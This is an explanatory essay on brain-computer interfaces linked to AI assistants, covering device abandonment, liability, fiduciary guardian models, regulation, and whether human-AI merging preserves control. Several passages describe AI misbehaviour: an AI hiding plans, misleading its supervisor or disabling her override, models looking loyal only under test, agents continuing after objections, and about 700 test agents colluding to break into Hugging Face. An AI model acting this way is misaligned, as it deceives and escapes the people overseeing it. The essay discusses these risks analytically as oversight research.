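Updates can help users greatly, as when Neuralink restored Noland Arbaugh's cursor control by changing an algorithm. But the same access lets a company change how much weight a speech decoder gives to the brain signal, and a user might notice only that her sentences had become a little more ordinary. AI suppliers also change their models. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because so many people objected. After a change like that, a BCI user would have to relearn what her assistant does with a short command, even though her implant had not changed.

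Companies also have reasons to want the recordings. According to *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025), Synchron sees its implants as enabling "population-level neural data collection" to train AI. In 2023, however, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete the brain recordings of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had complained that he couldn't export his data without paying for a licence.

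### When the maker fails

The best-documented case of lost support is the Argus II, an eye implant made by the Californian company Second Sight. Its 60 electrodes on the retina gave people with an inherited form of blindness a crude sense of light and shape. Europe approved it in 2011, and the United States followed in 2013 under a scheme for rare conditions that requires only "probable benefit". *Brain-computer interface commercialization* reports that Second Sight began phasing the device out in 2019 and stopped all technical support in 2020. More than 350 people have the implant, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

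Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when her implant beeped and shut down, and the patches of light and dark it let her see vanished, according to a magazine account reprinted by Science Friday. Any implant can fail like this, but after 2020, people with her type of implant had no manufacturer to call when it did. *Orphan medical devices* (Akodad, Haon and colleagues, 2026) reports that limited support resumed after a merger, using replacement parts from the remaining stock.

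Rita Leggett had an implant that warned her of seizures. It worked, but she had to have it removed after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that she and her husband had tried to remortgage their house to buy the implant.

Bublitz and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to own a device that has become part of someone's body. They base this on the legal principle, which emerged from the abolition of slavery, that nobody can own another person's body or its parts. They also worry about monthly subscriptions and "app stores" for the brain. Ownership might have let Leggett keep her implant, but it would have done little for the Argus users, who kept their implants and lost the people who could repair them. Users of a speech BCI need protection against losing either the device or its support, because it depends on hardware in the head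 and on software that somebody has to maintain.

Neither the EU nor the US gives patients much protection when a maker stops supporting an implant. Akodad and colleagues found that EU law requires makers to give six months' notice before withdrawing a device but doesn't require anyone to keep it available. US law doesn't require makers to keep supplying a humanitarian device once it becomes unprofitable. They propose compulsory "exit insurance". If keeping one implant working cost $5,000 a year (an invented figure), ten years of support for 350 people would cost $17.5 million, or $50,000 each. That is about a third of the Argus II's reported price of $150,000, so insurance would be expensive but not unreasonable. The real cost would depend on whether another company could take over the software, so an insurer might require the maker to deposit its source code and repair manuals with a third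 party.

The word "abandonment" was defined only recently. Michael Okun's group searched 734 articles about neurological devices and found seven relevant, according to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. The group's definition includes failing to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support during a device's labelled lifetime, so it covers the Argus II case. Under the definition, whether a failed research trial such as NeuroVista's counts as abandonment depends on the circumstances. Developers disagree about such trials. One interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* had seen a participant's shock at having to give up a brain-controlled exoskeleton. Another called the matter a grey area, because participants consent after researchers repeatedly tell them they may not benefit.

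### One owner for the implant and the assistant

Elon Musk leads both Neuralink and the company behind Grok, the assistant in Neuralink's prototype. Common ownership lets engineers pass the decoder's uncertainty to the agent instead of a single sentence, and test an update to either one with the other. It also gives the user one company to call when something goes wrong.

But joint ownership of the implant and the assistant also gives one company a record of the user's brain signals, her requests and the assistant's actions. The company would decide which assistant starts by default, how hard it is to switch, and what to charge once she can't switch without losing functions she depends on. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and Akodad and colleagues use the term for the Argus II. Switching may also require brain surgery. If the company fails, she could lose the implant's support and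 the assistant together.

None of this shows that Neuralink has misused its position. Using separate suppliers also has a drawback, because each can blame the other for harm. A common standard for the connection would preserve some choice, since any implant that produced the standard signal could work with any assistant that accepted it. Bublitz and colleagues cite a May 2025 report that Apple would accept brain signals as an input category alongside touch, typing and voice. Users also need basic functions, such as typing and calling a carer, that work without an assistant.

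### Security

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that BCI hardware may combine chips and software from many vendors. A compromised part could leak recordings or distort the output in ways that are hard to detect, so they recommend isolating the parts from one another and giving each only the access it needs.

An assistant adds risks because it reads messages and web pages written by strangers and can act on the user's accounts. If the implant only records, an attacker could probably do the most damage through the assistant, by stealing money or sending false messages, without needing to understand brain signals. An implant that also stimulates the brain would make attacks considerably more dangerous.

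The update system needs particular protection because anyone who controls it has as much power over the device as its maker. Security also depends on continued support, since a company that goes out of business stops fixing newly discovered weaknesses. Disconnecting the implant from the internet would block remote attacks, but it would cut off the user's assistant if the AI model runs on a company's servers.

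### A payment to the wrong person

Suppose a woman with a speech BCI tries to say "pay Maren two thousand dollars". The decoder rates "Maren" as more likely, but a language model changes the name to "Karen". The agent finds a Karen in her contacts and sends the money.

Philosophers disagree about how far such a payment is the user's own act, partly because people normally act by moving their bodies. Steinert et al. (2018) describe BCIs as letting people do things "through thoughts", without the body as an intermediary. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, summarises their account as treating every BCI-mediated act as a "non-basic" action, one that a person performs by doing something else. A BCI user moves a cursor by imagining a movement, just as someone waves to a friend by raising a hand. The BCI user still acts, but her basic action is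 mental.

Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, in *When Thinking is Doing* (2020), would generally treat acts performed through a BCI like any others. They want the law to broaden its definition of action as "willed bodily movement" to include such acts. They also accept that some cases may deserve a different ethical judgment, because BCI users may be less able to control or foresee what happens.

Mehta argues that an act through a BCI can be voluntary but unintentional. She relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that a person acting intentionally must guide how the action unfolds, and that the action must match what they intended. When someone imagines several movements at once, the decoder may pick up one they didn't mean to carry out. Whether an act is intentional also depends on how we describe it. If John flips a switch to turn on the light and the heating comes on instead, he intentionally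 flipped the switch but unintentionally turned on the heating.

That distinction fits the payment well. The woman intentionally ordered a payment, but she didn't intentionally pay Karen. The action stopped matching her intention after the decoder had favoured the right name, so better control over her thoughts would not have helped.

Excusing users from everything that goes wrong would limit what they could do. If the law didn't treat BCI payments as their acts, banks would have no reason to accept them. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* makes a similar argument about assisted dying, that if users are liable for what they do to others through a BCI, they should also be able to make decisions about themselves through one. The public seems to agree that users are responsible. *Understanding Technology, Changing the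 World*, an editorial in *NanoEthics*, reports strong support for that view in a German survey by Jennifer Schmid and colleagues. BCI users tended to deny responsibility, at least for unsuccessful or harmful acts. They may be making excuses, but they also know better than the public how often the device makes errors.

*Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues that people who depend on BCIs may deserve more blame and punishment than others because of factors beyond their control. If two women gave the same order with the same care and one woman's decoder failed, only she would have anything to answer for.

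### Who pays?

Someone can owe compensation without being to blame. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a 2017 review, includes the suggestion that BCI users should be liable as drivers and dog owners are. That could make sense if the agent had sent a libellous message or a robot arm had injured a visitor. But here the user herself lost the money, so the question is whether she can recover it.

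Her simplest claim is against Karen, because courts generally let people recover money they paid by mistake. If Karen has disappeared, the bank is unlikely to help. US rules on unauthorised transfers don't normally cover transfers made by someone the customer gave access to, and a bank would probably argue that this includes an agent with her login. Under the EU's second payment services directive, a bank that pays the account number it received must try to recover the money but isn't liable for the error. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account, but this payment would pass because Karen's name matches her account.

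The implant maker may be at fault if it knew the decoder often confused names but still allowed payments without a safeguard. But American courts usually reject negligence and product-defect claims for purely financial loss, so a woman whose agent paid the wrong person would have to rely on the contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including defects from updates. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for financial loss alone. She would therefore have a much weaker case than someone scalded by a misdirected robot arm.

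Approving an implant could weaken some legal claims against its maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's strictest form of approval blocks most state-law claims that a device should have had a safer design. Nearly all current users are in trials, where federal rules forbid consent forms that waive a participant's right to sue for negligence.

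The model supplier would say that it provided a general language model and that the implant maker chose how much weight to give it. A contract between the two companies that the user has never seen may determine which of them is responsible. If the supplier knew that its model replaced uncommon names and had promised a version suitable for payments, the claim against it would be much stronger.

A clinician is the least likely of the four to bear the loss, because surgeons don't normally guarantee a language model's performance. A claim would need a more specific basis, such as a clinic telling a patient that the decoder was safe for banking when it knew the decoder's accuracy had fallen sharply.

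I would put most of the loss on whichever company could most easily have prevented it, usually the one that let a payment go through without asking the user to confirm an uncertain name. A user who ignored a clear warning should bear some of the loss, but only if they could have refused the payment quickly and reliably.

### Why the records matter

Each of these claims depends on which step produced the wrong name. The payment itself doesn't show that, but records of the decoded signal and of what the assistance layer did with it could.

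| What the records show | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The decoder favoured "Maren" and the language model replaced it | whoever supplied or configured the language model |
| The decoder chose "Karen" after its signal had drifted, without a warning | the implant maker |
| The final text read "Maren" but the agent chose Karen's account | the agent's supplier |
| The screen showed "Karen" and the user approved it | partly the user, depending on how easily she could refuse |
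| The clinic knew about the drift and did nothing | partly the clinician |

The records can show what the decoder detected, but they can't prove what the user meant. Suppose the recorded signal was three times as likely if she meant "Maren" as if she meant "Karen". An investigator who had thought the two equally likely would now put the probability that she meant Maren at 75%. An email from Maren asking for $2,000 would probably be stronger evidence. But if the system had saved only the final text, "Karen", the log would count against her.

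The records also have to identify the version of each model, since an update may have replaced the one that made the mistake. The company that holds them may be the one the user is suing, so she should have her own copy in a form that reveals later changes. However, a complete log may contain words she considered but never meant to say, and an opponent in court could ask to see them. Keeping full detail only for payments, messages and other consequential actions would reduce that risk.

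### Fiduciary AI

While lawsuits come after the harm, Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to prevent some of it by making BCI systems act as fiduciaries, the legal term for people such as lawyers and trustees who must put a client's interests before their own. They argue that a BCI user can't see how the software interprets her signals, often can't react before it acts, and may reveal things she isn't aware of.

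They propose three duties. Loyalty means avoiding conflicts of interest and disclosing any that could affect the user. Care means designing, testing and monitoring the system competently, and supporting the user's own decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent.

A separate "guardian model" would enforce these duties. The main model would decode the signal and propose an action, and the guardian would check the proposal against written rules before it was carried out. If the main model proposed sending recordings to an advertiser, the guardian would block the transfer. Developers would train the guardian on simulated cases graded by doctors, lawyers and ethicists, and on examples of how human fiduciaries behave. Outside reviewers would test it and watch for gradual changes. The design comes with no experiment to show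 that it works.

The guardian might well let the payment to Karen through, because nothing about it looks disloyal. Preventing that mistake is a matter of care, and the guardian would need the decoder's original scores to see that "Maren" was the more likely name.

An assistant's loyalty to its user is much harder to check than its accuracy. Suppose two pharmacies are equally good, but one pays the assistant's supplier a commission, and the assistant chooses that one 55% of the time instead of half the time. An auditor could run the same requests with and without the commission, but would need about 1,600 requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual level of statistical significance. A user who placed five orders a week would take about six years to make 1,600 purchases, and she would never see what the assistant would choose without the commission.

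The auditor could miss disloyalty because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, a model may learn to look loyal in tests and behave differently in use. A guardian from the same company may also share the main model's blind spots or serve the company's interests. If the guardian refuses too often, it becomes another way to overrule the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it should warn the user and ask questions instead of blocking her choice, which seems right for decisions that mainly affect her.

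Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that directors who owe duties to shareholders can't easily put users first. They were objecting to a proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, but the same objection applies to the company behind an AI model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest independent trusts to hold brain data, and public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to more than profit. Trusts look like the stronger safeguard, because a company can give up its public benefit status. Grok's maker, xAI, began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

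### The rules in December 2026

Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov argue that existing law does not address how a language model interprets brain data. This is largely true of the rules for implants and neural data, while general AI law covers more but still has gaps.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and lead them into decisions that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities caused by disability. The Act's introductory text mentions that brain interfaces could make manipulation easier. Article 5 therefore covers what an assistant does with a decoded command, regardless of who made the implant. It wouldn't cover an accidental misreading such as "Karen", and months of slightly too agreeable drafts would count only if someone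 could show significant harm.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems, override them and stop them safely, but it doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. An assistant sold as part of a medical implant could fall under Article 14, but a general shopping agent that only receives text from the implant probably wouldn't. The Act also lists "emotion recognition" as high-risk and defines it to include inferring a person's intentions from biometric data. Read literally, that definition could cover a BCI decoder, which would widen Article 14's reach.

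In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates the implant and any software intended for a medical purpose. Makers of connected devices must plan for security updates, and a maker can get advance approval for specified changes to an AI model. The agency normally reviews a product's non-medical functions only for their effect on the medical ones. It would therefore check whether the decoder works and whether an agent could interfere with it, but not whether the agent chooses a good taxi. General consumer law, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices, would apply to the agent.

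At least four states have passed laws on neural data, and these concern the data, not what an agent does:

- California lets consumers limit how businesses use it.
- Colorado requires consent, but covers only data used or intended for identifying someone, which may exclude a decoder that moves a cursor.
- Montana added neural data to its genetic privacy law.
- Connecticut's rules, in force since July 2026, cover signals from the central nervous system.

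California and Colorado also exempt much medical research, so their laws do little to protect today's trial participants. It is unclear whether a decoded sentence still counts as neural data once it reaches an AI company's server, where it looks like any other typed request. The federal MIND Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data, including its use for manipulation, and recommend rules. It would not settle that question or itself regulate implants or assistants.

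UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices, neural data and manipulation, so it is broad enough to include an AI assistant, but it doesn't bind governments or companies.

China divides the subject among several sets of rules. Its 2024 ethics guidelines for BCI research address the device and the user's autonomy, and its personal information law covers sensitive data, but neither sets detailed rules for an agent acting on a decoded command. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, however the user enters a request. Further rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. These newer rules probably matter more for an assistant that acts as a companion than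 for one that carries out tasks such as booking taxis.

Implants for healthy people have the least specific rules. Bublitz and colleagues found no country with clear and appropriate regulation for them. They propose banning these implants for children and keeping them off the market until makers can test their effects on thought, mood and behaviour under realistic conditions. They concede that moratoria have a mixed record, and that expensive tests could favour the largest companies unless governments help to pay. The moratorium also wouldn't cover AI assistants that people could use with an ordinary EEG headset.

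## Would joining human brains to AI keep advanced AI under human control?

Elon Musk wants healthy people to have brain implants because he expects AI to become far more intelligent than its users. He thinks people will keep control of AI only if they are joined to it. Sam Altman has made a similar argument.

### The case for a merge

Tim Urban explains Musk's reasoning in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk had tried to warn people about superhuman AI and concluded that people would build it anyway. A small group might then monopolise it, or the AI might pursue its own goals. He hopes a faster link between human brains and AI would help with both problems.

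Musk argues that people typing with two thumbs are so slow that the AI "is just going to go by itself", and that the more separate it is from people, the more likely it is to act against them. With a fast enough link, he says, it would become another layer of the user's mind. He compares this to the relationship between the cortex and the limbic system, a group of older brain structures involved in hunger, fear and other drives. The cortex is far better at planning, yet much of its planning serves those drives, and people don't experience this as taking orders from something else. By this argument, if AI served the cortex in the same way, it would work for human wants however intelligent it became.

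Musk wants to counter monopoly by giving everyone such an extension, which he called "a sort of democratization of intelligence" in an interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*. A lone Superman with bad intentions would be dangerous, but on Krypton, others with the same powers could stop him.

Altman argues that if two species both want to be dominant, they will fight, so people and AI should become "one team".

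Musk doesn't claim that a merge would solve everything. When Urban objected that computers would still think vastly faster than people after a merge, Musk replied that more bandwidth would be a step in the right direction. That is reasonable if a faster link gives people more control over the AI, but the link might also give the AI more influence over people.

### Enhancement, merge and alignment aid

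In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long distinguished three ideas that people often confuse. The third involves alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what people want.

| Idea | What it would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | help people think better or faster | a way to read from and write to the brain, and knowledge of which stimulation improves thinking |
| Merge | make a person and an AI work as one system | fast links in both directions, safer implants, and a clear account of who decides what |
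| Alignment aid | teach AI about human judgments from brain recordings | reading only, perhaps with a cap or a scanner |

Researchers can already experiment with the third. The other two require putting complex information into the brain, but implants can so far produce only simple sensations. For example, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* suggests that AI researchers could cooperate better by sharing concepts from brain to brain, but nobody knows how to transmit a concept.

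A merge is the hardest to assess because its supporters rarely say what it would consist of. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), found no clear explanation and worked out several possibilities: the person could supply the AI's values, do part of its thinking, or overrule its decisions.

Suppose an AI manages a city's electricity. In the first version, it shows a supervisor possible outcomes, such as higher bills or a blackout in one district, and scores each one by her brain's response. In the second, she decides which power stations to build over the next twenty years and the AI decides when to run them. In the third, she can cancel anything it does.

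She could do all of this in an ordinary control room with a screen and a keyboard. The main objection niplav raises is that most proposals for merging only speed up interaction with a computer. In the first version, an implant might do more if it could read her values directly. But niplav doubts that the brain stores values in one place, or separates a person's ultimate goals from the means of achieving them.

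### If the AI wants something else

Joining a supervisor's brain to an AI does not remove a conflict between their goals. If their goals already match, the link may be convenient, but it isn't what makes the AI safe.

Suppose engineers have trained the electricity AI to cut costs, and the supervisor keeps cancelling cheap plans that would leave a hospital without backup power. Each cancellation worsens the AI's score. A system that pursued only a better score would have a reason to hide such plans from her, describe them misleadingly or disable her override. niplav points out that removing the human's influence would help a misaligned system achieve almost any goal. This argument depends on the AI pursuing its goal single-mindedly, which may not be true of a real system. But AI agents have already carried on after users objected, so an override can fail even without a superintelligence.

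Musk's comparison of AI to the cortex is weakest here. The cortex and the limbic system share one body and die together, whereas an AI can run without any particular user. Even the cortex sometimes overrides the older drives, as when people diet, fast or take vows of celibacy.

Urban imagines that when the AI solves a problem, its user will say "I got it", because the answer will feel like her own thought. But experiments with shared cursors have shown that people can feel they caused something they didn't. If the AI's suggestions felt like the user's own ideas, she would find it harder to notice that they served someone else's purpose.

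An AI that can stimulate the brain might also influence the user without persuading her. niplav suggests that people evolved some resistance to manipulation through speech, because their ancestors constantly faced it, but none to signals sent straight to their neurons. A link that only reads brain activity removes this danger, though the AI could still manipulate what the user sees. In niplav's example, a person inspects an AI's internal workings with software tools, and the AI alters those workings so that it seems to suffer from a lack of freedom. This could also happen to someone without an implant.

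The link between the brain and the AI contains a second AI, the decoder. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) describes the decoder as a learned model that stands between human intent and machine action, and so can fail in some of the ways that worry alignment researchers. It may score well on its task without following the brain signal faithfully, or pass a formal safety test and still go wrong in use. Anyone who relies on a merge for safety has to establish that both the decoder and the AI it connects to are reliable.

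Giving everyone an AI might still prevent a monopoly, but people don't need implants for that, because they can have their own assistants on their phones. Billions of assistants also wouldn't check one another much if they all ran on the same few models, since one flaw or bad update could affect them all.

### How long a tenfold gain would last

Even if the link is safe and makes a human supervisor better at her job, niplav argues, she would improve only by a fixed multiple while AI kept improving. If an implant made her twice as good and the AI then became twice as capable, she would be no better matched to it than before.

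If AI's relevant ability doubles every T months, a one-off gain of g lasts

t = T × log₂ g

With a doubling every four months, a tenfold gain is worth log₂ 10, or 3.32 doublings, and therefore lasts about 13 months. Much larger gains don't last proportionately longer:

| One-off gain for the supervisor | AI doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
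| 10 times | 10 months | 13 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 27 months | 80 months |

The four-month figure comes from measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time of this horizon since 2024 at 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time.

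The 13 months illustrate the argument and are not a forecast, partly because task length is an imperfect measure of how hard an AI is to supervise. A person can often check finished work much faster than she could have produced it, so doubling the length of a task needn't double the work of checking it. But if a plan rests on ideas she doesn't understand, reading it ten times as fast won't help. METR's tasks are also mostly technical work with clear criteria for success, unlike many decisions a supervisor has to judge. And METR (May 2026) says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, although the strongest model it had tested was already at that level.

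The tenfold gain is also hypothetical. Neuralink's record with a cursor is 11.32 bits a second, against 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person with a mouse. That is 1.13 to 1.42 times as fast, which would offset only three weeks to two months of growth at a four-month doubling time. If deliberate behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, a better implant may not add much.

Implants will improve too, so the gain could be repeated. But Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years. At a four-month doubling time, AI would double 21 times in that period. Recording more neurons also doesn't guarantee that a person can express more.

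### One supervisor and 1,200 agents

A supervisor may also have to oversee many agents at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

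If each item contained 50 words (an assumed figure), someone reading four words a second would have needed 243 hours to read them all, or about six working weeks. The attack lasted three days. A person who could read and understand text ten times as fast would have needed about 24 hours, so in this case a tenfold gain could have made a difference.

Joining human brains to AI would not keep advanced AI under human control for long if the number of agents grew quickly. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, which summarises a report from the research group Forethought, reports that the number of AI models people can run is growing 25-fold each year. If the number of messages grew at the same rate, the faster reader would need about 600 hours to read three days' worth a year later. The growth in the number of agents alone would cancel her tenfold gain in under nine months.

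A supervisor could have other AI models read all the messages and send her the 50 most suspicious, which she could read in about ten minutes without an implant. Her safety would then depend mainly on whether those models chose the right 50, and an implant wouldn't improve their choice.

### Pressure to drop the human

The human may also become the slow part of a merged system. Suppose an AI does a job in one minute and a person takes ten minutes to approve it, for a total of 11 minutes. An implant that made the person ten times as fast would cut this to two minutes. If the AI then became ten times as fast, the job would take 1.1 minutes, but a competitor that skipped the approval would finish in 0.1 minutes. Companies would then have a strong reason to leave the person out, as niplav warns.

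People may keep a role even where AI alone is faster, because customers may insist on human approval and governments can require it. But then the approval requirement keeps the person in charge, and it would also work for someone using a keyboard instead of a brain-computer interface.

Older objections concern how capable a merged system could become. In his 2014 book, as summarised in *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence and that healthy people could get most of the benefits from devices outside the body, without surgery. Hugo de Garis argued that the electronic part of a hybrid would so outweigh the biological part that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. Ray Kurzweil, who favours linking brains to computers, thought doing so would let people keep pace with AI for only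 a couple more decades.

If the brain and the machine contribute equally at first and the machine's contribution doubles every year, the brain will supply less than 0.1% of the total after ten years. The person would then add almost nothing to what the system could do, but she might still decide what it did, much as a captain steers a ship without supplying its power. niplav makes a similar distinction, noting that Bostrom's chapter asks whether implants could produce superintelligence, not whether the result would be safe. The small human share becomes a problem for control if the merged system has to compete with AI that has no human part.

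Useful implants may also arrive too late. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares enhanced people to cyborg horses. Someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but not before other people built the car. The page also says that screens already deliver information to the brain very well. Musk told Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities would be able to use implants in about eight to ten years. Nearly ten years later, implants remain experimental and almost all their users have a disability.

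### A short critical period

I think the best reply to the constant-gain argument is that a temporary gain could still be valuable. There may be a period of months when AI is powerful enough to do great harm but people can still understand and correct it. If working faster let a supervisor catch one dangerous plan during that time, it wouldn't matter that her advantage disappeared a year later.

For this to work, the implant has to be ready before the period begins, the right people have to be willing to have surgery, and the implant has to help them more than it helps the people making AI more powerful. niplav sees no reason to expect that advantage, since both groups could buy the same device. Slowing AI development would help in a similar way. At a four-month doubling time, a 13-month delay would leave the supervisor in the same position as a tenfold gain, without surgery, but governments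 and companies would have to agree to it.

In a talk called *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Tom Burns considers whether interfaces could help humans oversee advanced AI in real time within five years. The talk's description presents this as a project to plan future research and gives no results.

### Brain data without a merge

Alignment aid avoids many of these problems because the person and the AI stay separate. Developers already train models on human feedback, usually by asking people which of two answers they prefer, but they learn little about the reasons for each choice. Someone may reject an answer because it is false, cruel or merely boring, and a brain recording might help distinguish these reactions.

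In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) suggest using brain recordings to train a model on how people reach decisions as well as what they decide. They expect this to help most with judgments that people find hard to explain, such as moral ones. So far, the benefits shown have been in other abilities. Speech models became better at some language tasks after researchers trained them further on brain scans of people listening to stories. But an attempt to improve language models with scans of people making moral decisions brought no benefit, possibly because there was too little data. When they wrote the paper, Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration directly relevant to AI safety.

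Brain data also has to be worth collecting. Mineault and colleagues found that the best implants conveyed about 13 bits a second, while functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood flow in the brain by shining light through the skull, conveyed only 0.078. Someone who pressed a "yes" or "no" button every five seconds would convey up to 0.2 bits a second. An fNIRS headband is therefore useful only if it reveals something people can't or won't report.

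*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fNIRS could show how well an AI was doing. Twenty-five people watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple video games, and software used their brain activity to classify the performance as good or bad. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms, was 67%, falling to 46% when it had to separate good, poor and very bad performance. The researchers didn't use these signals to train an AI, but they describe doing so as the next step.

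In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move a can without hitting other objects. Its reward depended partly on error-related potentials, the brain's responses to mistakes. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with this reward, compared with 54% with a detailed score that engineers had designed and 0% with only rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions.

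That result is promising, but nobody watched the simulated arm. The EEG came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a real robot. The software presumably needed another way to detect the simulated arm's mistakes before it could choose a suitable recording. If so, the experiment shows that an AI can learn from a noisy signal of this kind, but not that brains can supply judgments the engineers couldn't have programmed. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports that signals from nearly all of its 12 participants sped up learning, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate. The EEG system that retried unsatisfactory images tested a related idea with live users, but it didn't train the image model.

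None of these signals can reveal a mistake that the person hasn't noticed. This matters much more when an AI proposes something its supervisor can't fully understand than when a robot drops a block. If she likes a plan because she has missed its flaw, her brain will signal approval, and an AI that learns from the signal will learn to produce more plans like it.

Better brain data could also make AI more powerful. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety* (Bain, McCay and Singh, 2026) suggests that such data could help researchers build more human-like models that need less data and energy. More people could then develop advanced AI, including some who are careless about safety.

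Much of the recent work is still at the planning stage. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) calls the methods Mineault and colleagues propose compelling in theory but "rather ambitious" for today's neuroscience and machine learning. Foresight Institute's *Ninon Lizé Masclef* describes a 2026 fellowship project to measure how far an AI's internal representations are from human imagination. Even a close match would not show that the AI had good goals, since two people can picture the same thing and still have different goals.

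The experiments so far test whether brain signals can help train or guide an AI. None of them tests Musk's larger claim by comparing how well people control a capable AI with and without a brain-computer interface.
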